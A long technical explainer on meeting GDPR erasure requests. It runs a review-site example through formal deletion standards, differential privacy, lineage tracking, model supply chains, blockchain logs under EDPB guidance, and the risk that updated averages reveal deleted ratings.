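A review site cannot meet the other half. In the real execution, visitors saw a mean of 4.3 and read about cold eggs, and in the ideal execution they saw neither. The site cannot change this later, so it breaks the standard as soon as one visitor opens the page. For the same reason, the standard catches the leak from a saved page, which the EDPB's with-and-without test misses.

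Garg and colleagues define a conditional version of the standard for a company that passes data to another company. Suppose the site rents storage from a larger firm and forwards every deletion request to it. If the firm also deletes properly, the two systems together can end up with no trace of Dana, and the site meets the conditional standard. This works for a cloud provider but not for readers, because the site cannot delete what they remember.

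The standard also has consequences an engineer might not expect. If files sit next to each other in memory, the gap left by a deleted file can reveal its size and perhaps its owner. A history-independent data structure prevents this because its layout depends only on its present contents. A sorted list, for example, looks the same whether or not someone once added an item and removed it. The site also needs to check who makes each request. If a stranger could post under Dana's name, Dana's deletion would remove the stranger's post too, and its absence would show that Dana had been there.

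Strictly applied, the standard doesn't allow the site to keep any record that it deleted something. That conflicts with the EDPB's advice to keep a list of erasure requests in case the site has to restore a backup. Garg and colleagues describe a possible variant in which the ideal Dana sends messages of the same kind with different contents instead of staying silent. The site could then record that it had erased something, but not what, so the list would probably be allowed.

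An operator cannot know about some links between records. Suppose a user gives the site a name, receives a code that the site calculates from it, and then pastes the code into a second record as ordinary text. If the user later deletes only the name, the code still contains information about it, but the site cannot know this. The definition excludes such cases by assuming that people delete everything they sent and do not pass any of it to other users. It also assumes an honest operator, since a dishonest one could always keep a secret copy. Whether outsiders can check compliance is a separate problem.

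### Deletion as control over future use

*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) starts from the objection that a standard no review site can meet is of little use to someone who runs one. It argues that a person can reasonably want to take data back without having wanted it kept secret. Under its standard, deletion-as-control, the site may use Dana's data freely until Dana asks for erasure. After that, the site's memory and behaviour must not depend on the data, except through what other people have already done in response to it.

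The formal definition keeps the real execution and changes the ideal one. In the new ideal execution, a fresh copy of the site receives exactly the messages that other people sent in the real execution, without Dana's. The site's memory after the real deletion has to be one that this replay could plausibly have produced. The replay includes other people's posts and questions, but the fresh copy generates its own answers.

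Suppose that Priya, one of the nine other raters, had meant to give the café five stars but gave it four after reading about Dana's cold eggs. If Dana had never used the site, the nine ratings would have added up to 43, with a mean of 4.78. The as-if-never-collected standard requires that figure, but the site can't calculate it without knowing what Priya would have given. In the replay, Priya still gives four stars, so the mean is 42 ÷ 9, or 4.67, the same figure the site gets by deleting Dana's row and recomputing.

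The replay also determines what happens to copies. If another user quoted Dana's review in a post, the post may stay because it is that user's message. If the site's assistant wrote a summary that mentions the cold eggs, the stored summary has to change, because it is the site's own work and in the replay the assistant answers the same question without having seen Dana's review. The GDPR adds a duty that the definition lacks, which is that a controller that has made data public must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers processing it about the erasure request.

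"Plausibly" means that the replay may use different random choices from the real execution, as long as they are about as likely as the real ones and lead to the same memory. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a system that mixes messages into a secret random starting value. In a version with decimal digits, the system picks a random digit, adds each rating to it, keeps only the last digit of the result and forgets where it started. If it starts at 3, the ten ratings, which add up to 43, bring it to 6. If it starts at 4, the nine ratings without Dana's also bring it to 6. Since 4 was as likely a start as 3, the stored 6 is equally plausible without Dana. The digit is useless as a measure of the café, but the example shows that a system can sometimes satisfy a deletion standard without doing anything in response to a deletion request.

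Cohen and colleagues compare four definitions of erasure on four simple systems. One definition, simulatable deletion, is Godin and Lamontagne's 2021 attempt to loosen the standard that a system should end up as if it had never collected the person's data. Simulatable deletion lets a controller keep anything about a person that someone else has already seen. In the table, "empty" means that a system can satisfy the definition without deleting anything.

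| Definition | Private file storage | Public bulletin board | Model trained once | Public directory with usage statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if never collected | Works | Impossible | Works | Impossible |
| Machine unlearning | Does not apply | Does not apply | Works | Does not apply |
| Simulatable deletion | Works | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Deletion as control | Works | Works | Works | Works |

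The review site is a bulletin board with statistics and a model attached, so only deletion as control fits all of it. Deletion as control is also generally weaker than the as-if-never-collected standard. Cohen and colleagues prove that a system that meets the stricter standard also meets theirs, with some restrictions on how the person behaves. Without those restrictions, a system can meet the stricter standard and still fail theirs. In an example they construct, anyone who knows a user's account code can tell the controller to ignore that user's deletion request. The system passes the stricter test, which assumes that users never give such a code to anyone, but it fails deletion as control.

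The 2020 definition, though written by specialists, also had a loophole that let a controller comply without deleting anything. The controller could encrypt its memory with its own random numbers, which the earlier model did not count as part of that memory. The revised definition lets the program read each random number only once, so it has to store any that it will use again.

Deletion as control has weaknesses of its own. It does not cover the saved page, because the reader obtained the mean of 4.3 while the site was still free to show it. It also ignores how hard information is to find. Google removes links from searches for a person's name but leaves them in other searches, which makes the information harder to find without deleting it. Cohen and colleagues concede that neither their definition nor earlier ones can describe this partial protection. A failure under their definition also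 does not correspond to any particular attack, so an auditor who finds a failure may struggle to say who could exploit it.

### Limits on what others can infer

Dana may care more about what people can find out than about the state of the site's memory. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) defines erasure in those terms. After a value is deleted, the remaining data must not make that value easier to infer than it was just before the system first stored it.

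The order in which data arrives therefore matters. In their example, a database contains the rule that people in Irvine, California, have area code 714 or 949. Alice enters her area code, 949, and later adds that she lives in Irvine. If she then deletes the area code, the system has to delete the city as well, because the city narrows the area code to two possibilities, and nobody could have made that inference when she entered the area code. If she had entered the city first, it could stay, because anyone could already have made the same inference.

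To apply the rule, the operator lists the dependencies between pieces of data, each with a condition that specifies which records it links. Let dep(v) be the set of dependencies through which someone could infer a value v, directly or through a chain of other values. After the deletion, dep(v) may contain only dependencies that were in it when the system first stored v. If it contains any others, the system deletes more values until those dependencies are no longer in dep(v).

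Suppose the review site sends a voucher to anyone who gives one or two stars, and Dana asks it to erase only her rating. The voucher record came later and reveals that the rating was low, so the site must erase it too. If tax law requires the site to keep the record, the site can't follow the rule. The stored mean of 4.3 also breaks the rule when the other nine ratings are visible, but the site can fix this by recomputing the mean, without deleting anything else. In the 2025 design, the system reconstructs all derived data after a deletion, and users can't ask for derived data to be deleted directly. A controller that follows European law would need to let people request the deletion of profiles and inferences about them.

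Finding the smallest set of extra deletions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. On real data, the sets were small. The researchers tested five datasets, erasing 100 random values for each kind of base data covered by their rules. The average number of extra deletions ranged from 0.29 on Twitter data to 17.6 on a standard benchmark of customers and orders. Deleting every dependent value, as many databases do automatically, would have removed about 837 and 722 values respectively. Most of the reduction comes from leaving older data alone. On the Twitter data, even a method that looked for the smallest set removed 321 values on average when it ignored what people could already have inferred.

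The rule adds little overhead because its guarantee is limited. In the salary example, anyone who knows the pay ladder can infer the deleted band B4 from the level L4. If the company had recorded the employee's level before the salary, the rule would let the level stay, because the band could already be inferred when the salary was stored. That is a reasonable limit on what the company owes for having stored the salary, but an employee who asked it to delete the salary may be surprised that colleagues can still work out the band.

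In their 2026 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues propose a standard that limits how much an observer's belief about a deleted value can change after seeing both the remaining data and the pattern of deletions. Suppose a regular customer of the café thinks there is a 5% chance that Dana gave it one star. If the stored mean is still the old 4.3, the customer can combine it with the nine other ratings and become certain that she did. The customer's estimate stays at 5% if the mean has been updated to 4.67 and the customer doesn't know the old one.

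Reducing one kind of leakage can increase the other, as with the blanked-out fields in the salary table. Deleting entire accounts regardless of their contents would hide more, because what gets deleted would no longer depend on the value, but other users would lose more data. Chakraborty and colleagues think the most promising methods lie in between, accepting a small, known leak in exchange for far fewer deletions. A site could also reveal less by processing several requests together, so that no single change stands out.

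Any such guarantee is only as reliable as the list of dependencies. Existing methods treat each dependency as either present or absent, so they miss weak clues that are informative together. The guarantee can also fail later. If the site uses stored figures to add a chart of each café's monthly average a year after Dana left, the 4.3 will be back on the page. The operator therefore has to recheck old erasures whenever it publishes something new.

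### Differential privacy

The standards so far apply when someone asks to leave. Differential privacy applies when the site first computes a result, and limits how much any one person can affect it. A computation A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's entry, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S].

Here Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0, the data has no effect on the result. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so changing Dana's entry can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. A common variant adds a small probability, δ, to the right-hand side. The computation has to involve randomness, usually noise that the site adds to the result before publishing it.

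This limits how much an observer can infer, regardless of what they already know. With ε = 0.1, the customer who gave a 5% chance to a one-star rating could raise that estimate to at most about 5.5% after seeing one result, even if they knew all nine other ratings. Differential privacy therefore limits in advance the difference that the EDPB's with-and-without test is meant to detect. However, Cohen and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the law treats differentially private results as anonymous.

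A site can satisfy a deletion standard without changing a published result if that result would have been almost as likely without Dana's data, because there is then almost nothing to remove. Cohen and colleagues prove that a controller satisfies deletion as control if it trains a model with differential privacy, deletes the training data and then ignores all later deletion requests. Machine unlearning, by contrast, requires updating the model to reflect only the remaining data. If everyone requested deletion, the unlearned model would have to be about as useless as one trained on nothing, while the differentially private model would work as well as before.

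Thudi and colleagues objected to this in 2022, arguing that unlearning is not well defined if a controller can do nothing and still claim to have unlearned the data. Cohen and colleagues disagree, because the controller did the work earlier, when it limited each person's influence. That is a good answer for Dana, whose influence was negligible from the start. It is less convincing when the complaint is that a company should never have had the data. Cohen and colleagues also say that differential privacy should not protect a company from an order to give up a model built on data it obtained without proper consent.

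Details outside the formula can easily break the guarantee. Suppose the site publishes a score only when a café receives its tenth rating. Anyone who sees the score then knows that there was a tenth rater, however much noise it contains. Garg and colleagues avoid this by publishing at a random time and always computing the summary from a random sample of the same size. The site must still delete Dana's review and rating, because the guarantee covers only the noisy result. It also can't add the guarantee to a figure it has already published. For a café with ten ratings, noise strong enough for ε = 0.1 would swamp the mean, so the method suits results that draw on thousands of people.

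The protection also weakens as more people leave. Suppose fifty members of a cycling club ask for erasure. We can get from the dataset with their entries to one in which all fifty have changed by changing one entry at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^0.1, so fifty changes can multiply it by up to e^(50 × 0.1) = e^5.

| People whose entries change | Effective ε | Largest change in the probability of a result |
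|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | × 1.105 |
| 10 | 1 | × 2.7 |
| 50 | 5 | × 148 |

A result could therefore be 148 times as likely with the club's data as without it, so someone might learn a lot about the club as a whole. Each member still has the individual guarantee, which may be enough in law because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the GDPR gives the right to erasure to individuals. But a site that relies on differential privacy should still count its erasure requests and recompute its results from the remaining data when the total becomes large. For approximate methods of removing people's data from a trained model, the same inequality measures how close the result is to a retrained model.

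### Matching the standard to the data

The review site will probably need more than one standard. Physical deletion is the minimum for base records. Deletion as control suits the mean, the ranking and the assistant's summaries, because the site can recompute them and doesn't have to guess how other users would have behaved without Dana. A check on inference is worth adding wherever the remaining data is public. Differential privacy makes most sense for large statistics and models that are impractical to change with every request, but the site has to choose it before Dana signs up.

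| Standard | What Dana gets | What it costs other users | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | The rating no longer appears in results | Nothing | Which records are Dana's |
| Physical deletion | Nobody can recover the rating from storage | Almost nothing | Where every copy is and when each clean-up runs |
| As if never collected | No trace in the site's memory or in anything other people saw | Public reviews, which the site could not offer | Every use and every recipient of Dana's data |
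| Deletion as control | The site stops using the data, but other people's copies and reactions remain | Averages, rankings and recommendations that may change | Everything the site computed from Dana's data, and which content came from other users |
| Limits on inference | The rating is no easier to infer than before Dana gave it | Some related data, possibly their own | How pieces of data depend on each other and when each one arrived |
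| Differential privacy | The published result would have been almost as likely without Dana | Some accuracy | The value of ε, and how many people have asked to leave |

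## Tracing derived data and erasing the trace

Most of these standards assume that the review site knows what it computed from Dana's rating. Searching for Dana's name, account number or email address will not reveal this, because neither the mean of 4.3 nor the ranking contains any of them. The site needs lineage, a record of the data used to compute each piece of derived data. But a lineage entry that links Dana's rating to the café's mean is another record about Dana.

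### The closure of Dana's rating

Lineage forms a graph. Each piece of data is a point, and an arrow runs from every input to whatever the site computed from it. The closure of a record is the record together with everything that someone can reach from it by following the arrows. To find it, the site starts with Dana's rating, adds every object that an arrow leads to, does the same from each new object, and stops when nothing new turns up:

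- Dana's rating
  - the café's mean of 4.3
    - the city ranking
      - the copy of the ranking that a city guide takes every week
  - the April version of the recommendation model
    - the list of numbers that represents Dana's tastes
    - the suggestions that the site has stored for other users
    - the May version, if its training started from the April one
  - the entry in the log of ratings and scores

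Dana's review has a closure of its own, which includes its embedding and the assistant's summaries. A request to erase everything needs both.

The site has to check everything in the closure, but it doesn't have to delete all of it. It deletes the rating, then recomputes the mean, and then the ranking. If it rebuilds the ranking before the mean, it will sort the cafés by the old mean and leave this one below its rival. A safe rule is to repair an object only after repairing all of its inputs that are in the closure.

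Each version of an object needs its own point in the graph. The recommendation model influences where people eat, those people leave ratings, and the next model trains on their ratings. Without versions, the model would appear to derive from itself. The site also has to decide whether to draw an arrow from the model to those later ratings. Under deletion as control it doesn't need one, because a rating is the other user's own message, even if a suggestion prompted it. If the site did draw such arrows, most of its database might soon be in Dana's closure.

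An arrow shows that data went into a computation, but not that it changed the result. If a café has 5,000 ratings, its mean is in the closure of Dana's rating, but that one rating probably doesn't change the first decimal place. A missing arrow also doesn't prove that two pieces of data are unrelated. In the earlier salary example, the company did not compute level L4 from band B4, so no lineage graph would connect them, even though one reveals the other. A site that has promised to limit inference needs a list of such dependencies as well as its lineage.

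### How finely to track

The overhead of lineage depends on how much detail the site records. Suppose it holds 2 million ratings of 40,000 cafés, and each rating is a row with five fields: user, café, stars, text and date.

| Level | Example of what the site records | Amount to track | Means to recompute for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The table of means comes from the table of ratings | One link | All 40,000 |
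| Row | This mean comes from these ten ratings | 2 million links | Those of the cafés Dana rated |
| Value | This mean comes from the stars in these ten ratings, not from the text | Up to 10 million values | The same, or none if Dana wants only the text erased |

Tracking by dataset takes almost no work until a request arrives. The site then has to recompute every mean, but a database can average 2 million numbers quickly. Regenerating 40,000 AI-written summaries because of one review would take far more computation, so tracking by row is worth the storage for summaries. Tracking by value is worthwhile mainly when people ask for partial erasure, or when the site may keep some fields and not others.

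Linking a trained model to each row it used adds little. If the site retrains every night on all 2 million ratings, it would store 730 million links a year, and they would all show that the model depends on every rating. The site only needs to record that a model used the ratings table as it stood on 1 May, along with any rows left out of training. It can then check the date of Dana's rating and the omitted rows to see whether the model used her rating.

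The site can sometimes do without stored row links for the means too. If its code averages all ratings with the same café number, Dana's own row shows which mean to recompute. This works only while the row exists, so the site has to trace the mean before deleting the row. The site also has to know which version of the code produced the stored mean. If it used to ignore ratings from new accounts, today's code would misidentify which ratings went into last year's mean.

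### Why few systems keep such a record

Lineage has to extend across systems, and in a large company different teams own them. The team that runs the ratings database may not know that another team copies the means into a newsletter. Researchers have also mostly studied the easier cases. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich pointed out that most work on provenance, another name for lineage, had concerned relational databases and workflows. They knew of no work on how a deletion affects later steps such as data mining or prediction. They imagined that an engineer asked to erase data from caches and backups as well would say this required rebuilding the whole system.

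An early attempt at a company-wide solution came from IBM. Goldsteen, Douek and colleagues (2019), in *Forgotten @ Scale*, describe a pipeline for one of the company's security products, an online service with thousands of servers and hundreds of databases. Some existing tools looked for a person by searching for strings such as a name or an email address, which fails once a system has replaced those with a code. IBM instead built a registry that listed every system holding personal data, the types of data in it, how long to keep them, and the command for deleting them. A request then went through these steps:

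1. Someone opened a ticket identifying the person, and a reviewer could approve it or check for legal exceptions.
2. A program that ran at regular intervals picked up approved tickets and looked up the relevant systems in the registry.
3. It opened a separate task for each system and ran that system's deletion code, which the system's owners could write themselves and reuse in other regions.
4. Each system returned evidence, such as an extract from a log, an error, or confirmation that it had found no matching data.
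5. When every task had finished, the ticket could be closed, automatically or after a human review.

A retention rule could override the deletion. If the rule required the company to keep transactions for five years, the registry returned a refusal with the reason, and the pipeline logged it with the request.

The design solved the coordination problem, but it tracked data only by system and type and relied on each system's own code to find a person's rows. At the review site, such a pipeline could search the ranking table for Dana, correctly report that it had found no data, and close the task while the café still ranked below its rival. Goldsteen and colleagues acknowledged that locating everything about a person, including derived data, remained part of the main research gap. They also mentioned information-flow tracking, in which a program attaches a label to sensitive data and passes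 the label on to whatever it computes from that data. The labels would reach the ranking only if every program along the way preserved them. A few averages and one round of model training would also spread Dana's label to much of the site's data.

### Following the data to other organisations

The closure extends beyond the company, and the GDPR sets two duties to tell others about an erasure. Under Article 19, the controller must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. Article 17(2) applies when the controller has made the data public and so may not know who has it. The controller must then take reasonable steps to tell other controllers, and what is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost.

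If the review site sent Dana's rating to an analytics firm, Article 19 requires it to tell the firm about the erasure. If a travel blog copied Dana's review from the public page, Article 17(2) applies, and the site might reasonably contact the blogs it can find with a search. Article 19 covers the city guide's weekly copy of the ranking only if the ranking contains Dana's personal data, which is less clear. In each case the site's duty is to inform the recipient. A recipient that is itself a controller then has to decide whether it must erase its copy, while a contractor working for the site has to follow the site's instructions.

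The Spanish data protection regulator's *Blockchain and the right to erasure* (AEPD, 2024) treats it as mandatory to be able to identify the controllers processing data that someone has made public, although the law requires only reasonable steps. It describes a medical centre that spread a file of highly sensitive patient data through eMule, a file-sharing network, and could not control who downloaded it. The regulator's staff had to find the copies by their digital fingerprints, order people in Spain to remove them, and ask people elsewhere to do the same.

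Machine learning makes the chain longer. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic work and regulators' guidance on erasure across the companies that collect data, train models, adapt them and run them. Companies in such a chain typically know nothing about others more than one step away, according to a 2023 analysis by Cobbe, Veale and Singh that the paper cites. The paper defines "models in the dark" as models built from an earlier model without enough transparency for others to trace them. Any personal data in the earlier model can pass into these models.

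Suppose the review site licenses its recommendation model to a travel app. The app's owner trains the model further on its own bookings, and a hotel chain builds on that version. The app's owner knows about both the site and the hotel chain, but they don't know about each other. If Dana asks the hotel chain for erasure, the site's and the app's models remain unchanged. If Dana asks the site, the hotel chain may never hear about it.

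In principle, seeing one step ahead could be enough. If the site told the app, and the app erased Dana's data and told the hotels, the request would travel down the whole chain. But one company that ignores the message cuts off everyone after it. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three situations, which differ in how much the first company can do:

- **The company offers the model only as a service.** It has to update one copy, on its own machines.
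- **It gives the model to selected customers.** Article 19 applies. The French regulator expects the company to send them an updated version and, if necessary, to bind them by contract to use it.
- **It publishes the model for anyone to download.** Article 17(2) applies, but reaching everyone is nearly impossible. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

A published model could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does, but model files are often several gigabytes, and nobody can force users to install the new version. Updating the original also doesn't fix what others have built from it. The travel app would have to repeat its training on the site's new model, and the hotel chain would then have to repeat its training on the app's new model. Models that learn continually from new data have this problem even within one company, because each version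 depends on all earlier ones and a single erasure request can affect every version after the first.

Graßhoff and colleagues suggest standard procedures for deciding where in a chain to carry out the update, because the company that receives the request may not be the one with the resources to fulfil it. Their paper also suggests that a site that licenses out its model should keep a list of licensees with the version each received, and require them to pass on erasure notices. The paper is a review, so it doesn't measure how often requests get lost.

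### A log that nobody can edit

The site's log records that Dana's one-star rating went into the café's mean. After using the log to trace the rating, the site should delete that entry too, unless it has a ground for keeping it. Deleting the entry is simple if the log is an ordinary database table. But the site also keeps the log to settle complaints from café owners, and an owner who suspects the site of removing good ratings will not trust a log that the site can edit.

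A common solution is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to the text or find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each new hash is computed from the new entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it.

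Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so suppose the site uses a simplified version that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of stars and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from an agreed number, 10.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, 4 stars | 7 × 10 + 4 = 74 | 74 |
| Dana, 1 star | 7 × 74 + 1 = 519 | 19 |
| Sam, 5 stars | 7 × 19 + 5 = 138 | 38 |

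The site gives the last hash, 38, to an auditor, who can later rerun the calculation to check that the log is unchanged. If the site deletes Dana's entry, Sam's follows Priya's, and the calculation becomes 7 × 74 + 5 = 523, which gives 23 instead of 38. The auditor would see the same mismatch if the site had removed the rating as a favour to the café's owner, so the check can't distinguish a lawful erasure from tampering. The site can easily recalculate all the later hashes, but that doesn't help because the auditor still has the old one.

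The site could instead blank out Dana's entry and keep its hash, 19. Sam's entry then passes the check, since 7 × 19 + 5 still ends in 38. But anyone who sees the log can recover Dana's rating by trying all five possibilities. One star gives 19, and two to five stars give 20 to 23, so the rating must have been one star.

A real hash function is open to the same attack, because the attacker hashes guesses and never needs to reverse the function. Names are as easy to guess as ratings if the attacker has a list of users. There are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. A long review is much harder to guess, but anyone who saved a copy can hash it and confirm that it was once in the log. A hash of personal data can therefore still be personal data.

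### What the EDPB requires

The most detailed official rules for such logs are the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form on 7 July. A blockchain is a hash chain that many participants extend by agreement, each with their own copy. Some of the guidelines do not apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as the review site might. The EDPB still expects that organisation to assess whether it needs a blockchain, and considers that the protective measures in the guidelines may be useful for any chain that holds personal data.

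A controller cannot excuse itself by saying that erasure is technically impossible. It chose the technology, so it has to plan for erasure when it designs the system. If it receives a valid request, it must be able to make the data on the blockchain anonymous. This only works if the chain does not directly identify the person and the controller erases any data elsewhere that someone could reasonably use to identify them. If the controller has not planned for erasure, it may have to delete the whole chain.

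The EDPB also says that the difficulty of editing a blockchain does not by itself justify keeping data for as long as the chain exists. A controller that needs the data for a shorter time should not put it on the chain unless the controller can effectively prevent identification afterwards. Some public registers may need to show names permanently, but their controllers have to justify this and assess the risks first. If the design does not allow deletion of data about the parties to a transaction, the controller should not rely on their consent to record it.

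These rules cover more than an entry's text. Blockchain users appear under identifiers derived from cryptographic keys, and the EDPB treats these identifiers as personal data if someone could reasonably link them to a person. The same applies to event logs and receipts. Replacing "Dana" with a fixed code in every log entry would not be enough, because anyone who linked the code to Dana once could tell which entries were hers.

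During the public consultation, some respondents asked the EDPB to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant, and others complained that the guidelines would "ban Bitcoin". In its report on the responses, the EDPB (2026) granted neither group an exemption and mostly changed terminology. A company that uses one of the methods below therefore still has to show that the method works in its own case.

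### Emptying an entry without breaking the chain

The simplest method is to keep the personal data outside the chain. The log entry contains only a random number, and an ordinary table links that number to Dana's rating. When Dana asks for erasure, the site deletes the row, so the number is no longer linked to anything and the chain stays intact. But a random number alone is very weak evidence, since the site could change the row without the auditor noticing.

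A salted commitment closes that gap. The site mixes a secret random number, the salt, into the hash, and stores the salt and the rating outside the chain. In the toy version, if the site picks a salt of 60 for Dana's entry, then 7 × 74 + 1 + 60 = 579, and the hash is 79. Sam's entry has no salt, for simplicity, so 7 × 79 + 5 = 558, and the next hash is 58. The site gives 58 to the auditor.

While the salt exists, the site can show it to the auditor to prove that Dana gave one star. When Dana asks for erasure, the site destroys the salt and the rating but keeps the 79, so Sam's entry still passes the check. Guessing the rating no longer works, because 79 fits one star with a salt of 60, five stars with a salt of 56, and every rating in between with some other salt. In this toy version, the site could also cheat by telling the auditor that Dana gave five stars. Real commitment schemes make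 it infeasible to find a second combination that fits.

The EDPB considers that the strongest of these schemes, which it calls perfectly hiding, leaves only a useless remnant once the controller has deleted the data and the secret value. It is more cautious about ordinary salted hashes, which remain personal data while the salt exists. Once the salt is deleted, the protection depends on the salt having been long and random, nobody having leaked it, and the hash function remaining unbroken. Each entry also needs its own salt so that the site can erase Dana's without erasing everyone's.

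Once the entry is emptied, the café's owner can no longer check what it contained. The EDPB notes that such an entry loses its meaning and serves only to verify the rest of the chain. The method can also fail if other entries reveal the erased data. For example, if the log contains the other nine ratings and the mean of all ten, 4.3, anyone can work out the missing rating by subtraction, however good the salt was.

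### Destroying the key

In cryptographic erasure, the site encrypts Dana's entries with a key that it uses for nobody else and later destroys the key. Unlike a commitment, an encrypted entry keeps its content in the log, so staff with the key can read it there. Its main advantage is that destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once, including copies on old tapes that would be hard to edit.

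This works only if the site destroys every copy of the key. If it backed up its keys together with its data, restoring the backup brings both back. The EDPB treats encrypted personal data as personal data and warns that no encryption lasts forever. An attacker who copies the log today could read it once someone breaks the algorithm, perhaps with a quantum computer. This risk is small for a backup that the site overwrites after three months, but serious for a public chain that thousands of people keep indefinitely.

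The EDPB describes encryption and hashing as ways to reduce the risk of storing data on a blockchain, but in its section on individual rights it advises against recording personal data there in plain, encrypted or hashed form. It accepts a keyed hash or a commitment as proof that data exists elsewhere, when the controller really needs something on the chain. On a cautious reading, a controller should prefer a commitment and keep encrypted data in storage it can delete from.

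Destroying a key also doesn't change results that the site computed while it could still read the data, so the mean stays at 4.3 until the site recomputes it. A site could encrypt derived data under the keys of all its sources, but this is more practical for an assistant's summary of a few reviews than for a mean that everyone needs to see.

### Editing the chain

Participants can also agree to change the chain. The AEPD demonstrated this on a test network, where it aimed to erase the address of one account. The network ran Ethereum, a widely used blockchain system, and only known and authorised participants could add blocks.

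A separate computer searched its copy of the data for the address, checking transactions, the storage of small programs that run on the chain, the receipts they produce, and account balance records. It overwrote the address wherever it appeared. The AEPD put the changed records into a new version of the network's software. Each participant that installed it marked its new blocks. Once enough recent blocks had the mark, the software replaced the old records with the new ones on every updated participant's computer. Computers that joined later made the same change.

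The experiment shows that a blockchain is "immutable" more because its participants agree not to change it than because the technology prevents changes. The experiment is weaker evidence about large public networks, where some people could refuse the update and keep the old chain. The EDPB likewise says that such changes may not reach every copy. The AEPD copied the software to each computer by hand and does not present the method as ready for commercial use. Participants would also have to finish the update within the GDPR's deadline of one month, or three for complex requests.

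The review site has an easier option because it runs its log alone. It could start a new chain every month and delete each old one when the time for complaints has passed. If a request arrives earlier, it could empty Dana's entry by destroying its salt. If the site has no particular need to prove that it never altered the log, it could avoid the problem by using an ordinary table with restricted access. The EDPB recommends considering other tools in that case.

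### Replaying deletions after a restore

Restoring a backup can undo all of this work, because the backup contains the old mean, ranking and log as well as Dana's rating. When the site applies its list of erasure requests to the restored system, it has to repeat the whole erasure, and it should finish before visitors can see the system.

The list has to be stored apart from the backup, or the site will restore an old version of the list that doesn't mention Dana. It should identify records by number instead of by name, but it is still personal data while the site has a backup that links the number to Dana. The site needs each entry only until the last backup containing the erased data expires. If it keeps backups for 90 days and erases Dana's data on 1 June, the last backup containing the rating dates from 31 May and expires on 29 August. The site can then delete Dana's entry. The AEPD's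 procedure for its test network is stricter and requires every participant to purge its backups as part of the erasure, so that no copy is left to restore.

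## Removing a person from counts and averages

The café's mean is the simplest derived data to repair. Removing Dana's one-star rating raises it from 4.3 to 4.67. If the site keeps the old mean, Dana's rating still lowers the café's score, but if it publishes the new one, the change can disclose the rating.

### Updating a figure by subtraction

The site can remove Dana's rating from the average using only the old sum, the old count and her rating, without reading the other nine. It has to subtract her rating before it deletes her row, because the row contains that rating.

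In *Data Cube*, a paper from the 1990s, Gray, Bosworth and colleagues sorted database summaries by how much a system must store to compute them from parts. A mean needs only a sum and a count, but no fixed amount of storage is enough for a median, the middle value. They also noticed that deleting a value can be harder than adding one. A site can update a café's highest rating with one comparison when a new rating arrives, but if someone deletes the highest rating, the site has to search all the others for the next highest.

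| Figure | What the site has to keep | Effect of removing Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | The number | 10 becomes 9 |
| Sum | The sum | 43 becomes 42 |
| Mean | The sum and the number | 4.3 becomes 4.67 |
| Lowest rating | The other ratings, or a tally of them | 1 becomes 4 |
| Median | The other ratings, or a tally of them | Stays at 5 |
| Number of districts the raters live in | The number of raters from each district | Falls by one if nobody else lives in Dana's |

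Star ratings allow a shortcut because they have only five possible values. A tally of one 1, three 4s and six 5s is enough to calculate everything in the table except the last row, and the site can update it by removing the 1. A tally is less practical for amounts of money, which can take thousands of values. Some systems estimate the number of different visitors with a compact counter such as HyperLogLog. It keeps only certain maxima, so the site can't subtract a visitor and has to rebuild the counter from the remaining records.

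One rating also tends to count towards more figures than people expect. Suppose the site publishes mean ratings by café, by month and by the rater's age group, along with every combination of these and the overall mean. Each figure either uses or ignores each of the three categories, so Dana's rating contributes to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 figures, and a fourth category would double that to 16.

### Old values in views, dashboards and caches

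Many sites store such figures as a materialised view, a saved copy of a query's result. Gray and colleagues were surprised to find customers of Microsoft's SQL Server storing whole sets of totals this way. Those customers kept the totals current with triggers, small programs that run whenever the underlying table changes. A trigger on the ratings table could subtract one star from the café's sum and one rating from its count when Dana's row is deleted.

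This is quick, but errors accumulate. If the site sends deletions to the view through a message queue, and the queue delivers Dana's deletion twice, the sum falls to 41 and the count to 8, giving the café a mean of 5.1 out of 5. Numbering the deletions lets the site ignore repeats, and occasionally recalculating from the remaining rows corrects any other errors.

Dashboards often keep old values for longer than the database does. A dashboard of monthly means may recalculate only the latest month to save time. If Dana rated the café in March and leaves in June, the March figure still includes her rating until someone rebuilds the whole history. The order of updates also matters for caches, because if the site clears its page cache before updating the view, the next visit fills the cache with 4.3 again.

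Updating a count or average after removing a person does not make the new figure safe to publish. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that standard methods for maintaining views address whether a result is correct, but not what a change in it reveals.

### What two averages reveal

Call the old number of ratings n. The deleted rating is then

n × old mean − (n − 1) × new mean,

which for the café is 10 × 4.3 − 9 × 4.667 = 43 − 42 = 1.

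Rounding the average to one decimal doesn't prevent someone from working out a deleted rating. Suppose a café's average is shown as 4.3 from ten ratings, then as 4.7 from nine after one is deleted. For the first average, the ratings must add up to at least 42.5 and less than 43.5. Since ratings are whole numbers, their sum is 43. The nine remaining ratings must add up to at least 41.85 and less than 42.75, so their sum is 42, and the deleted rating was 1. One decimal is enough to determine the exact sum for any café with ten ratings or fewer.

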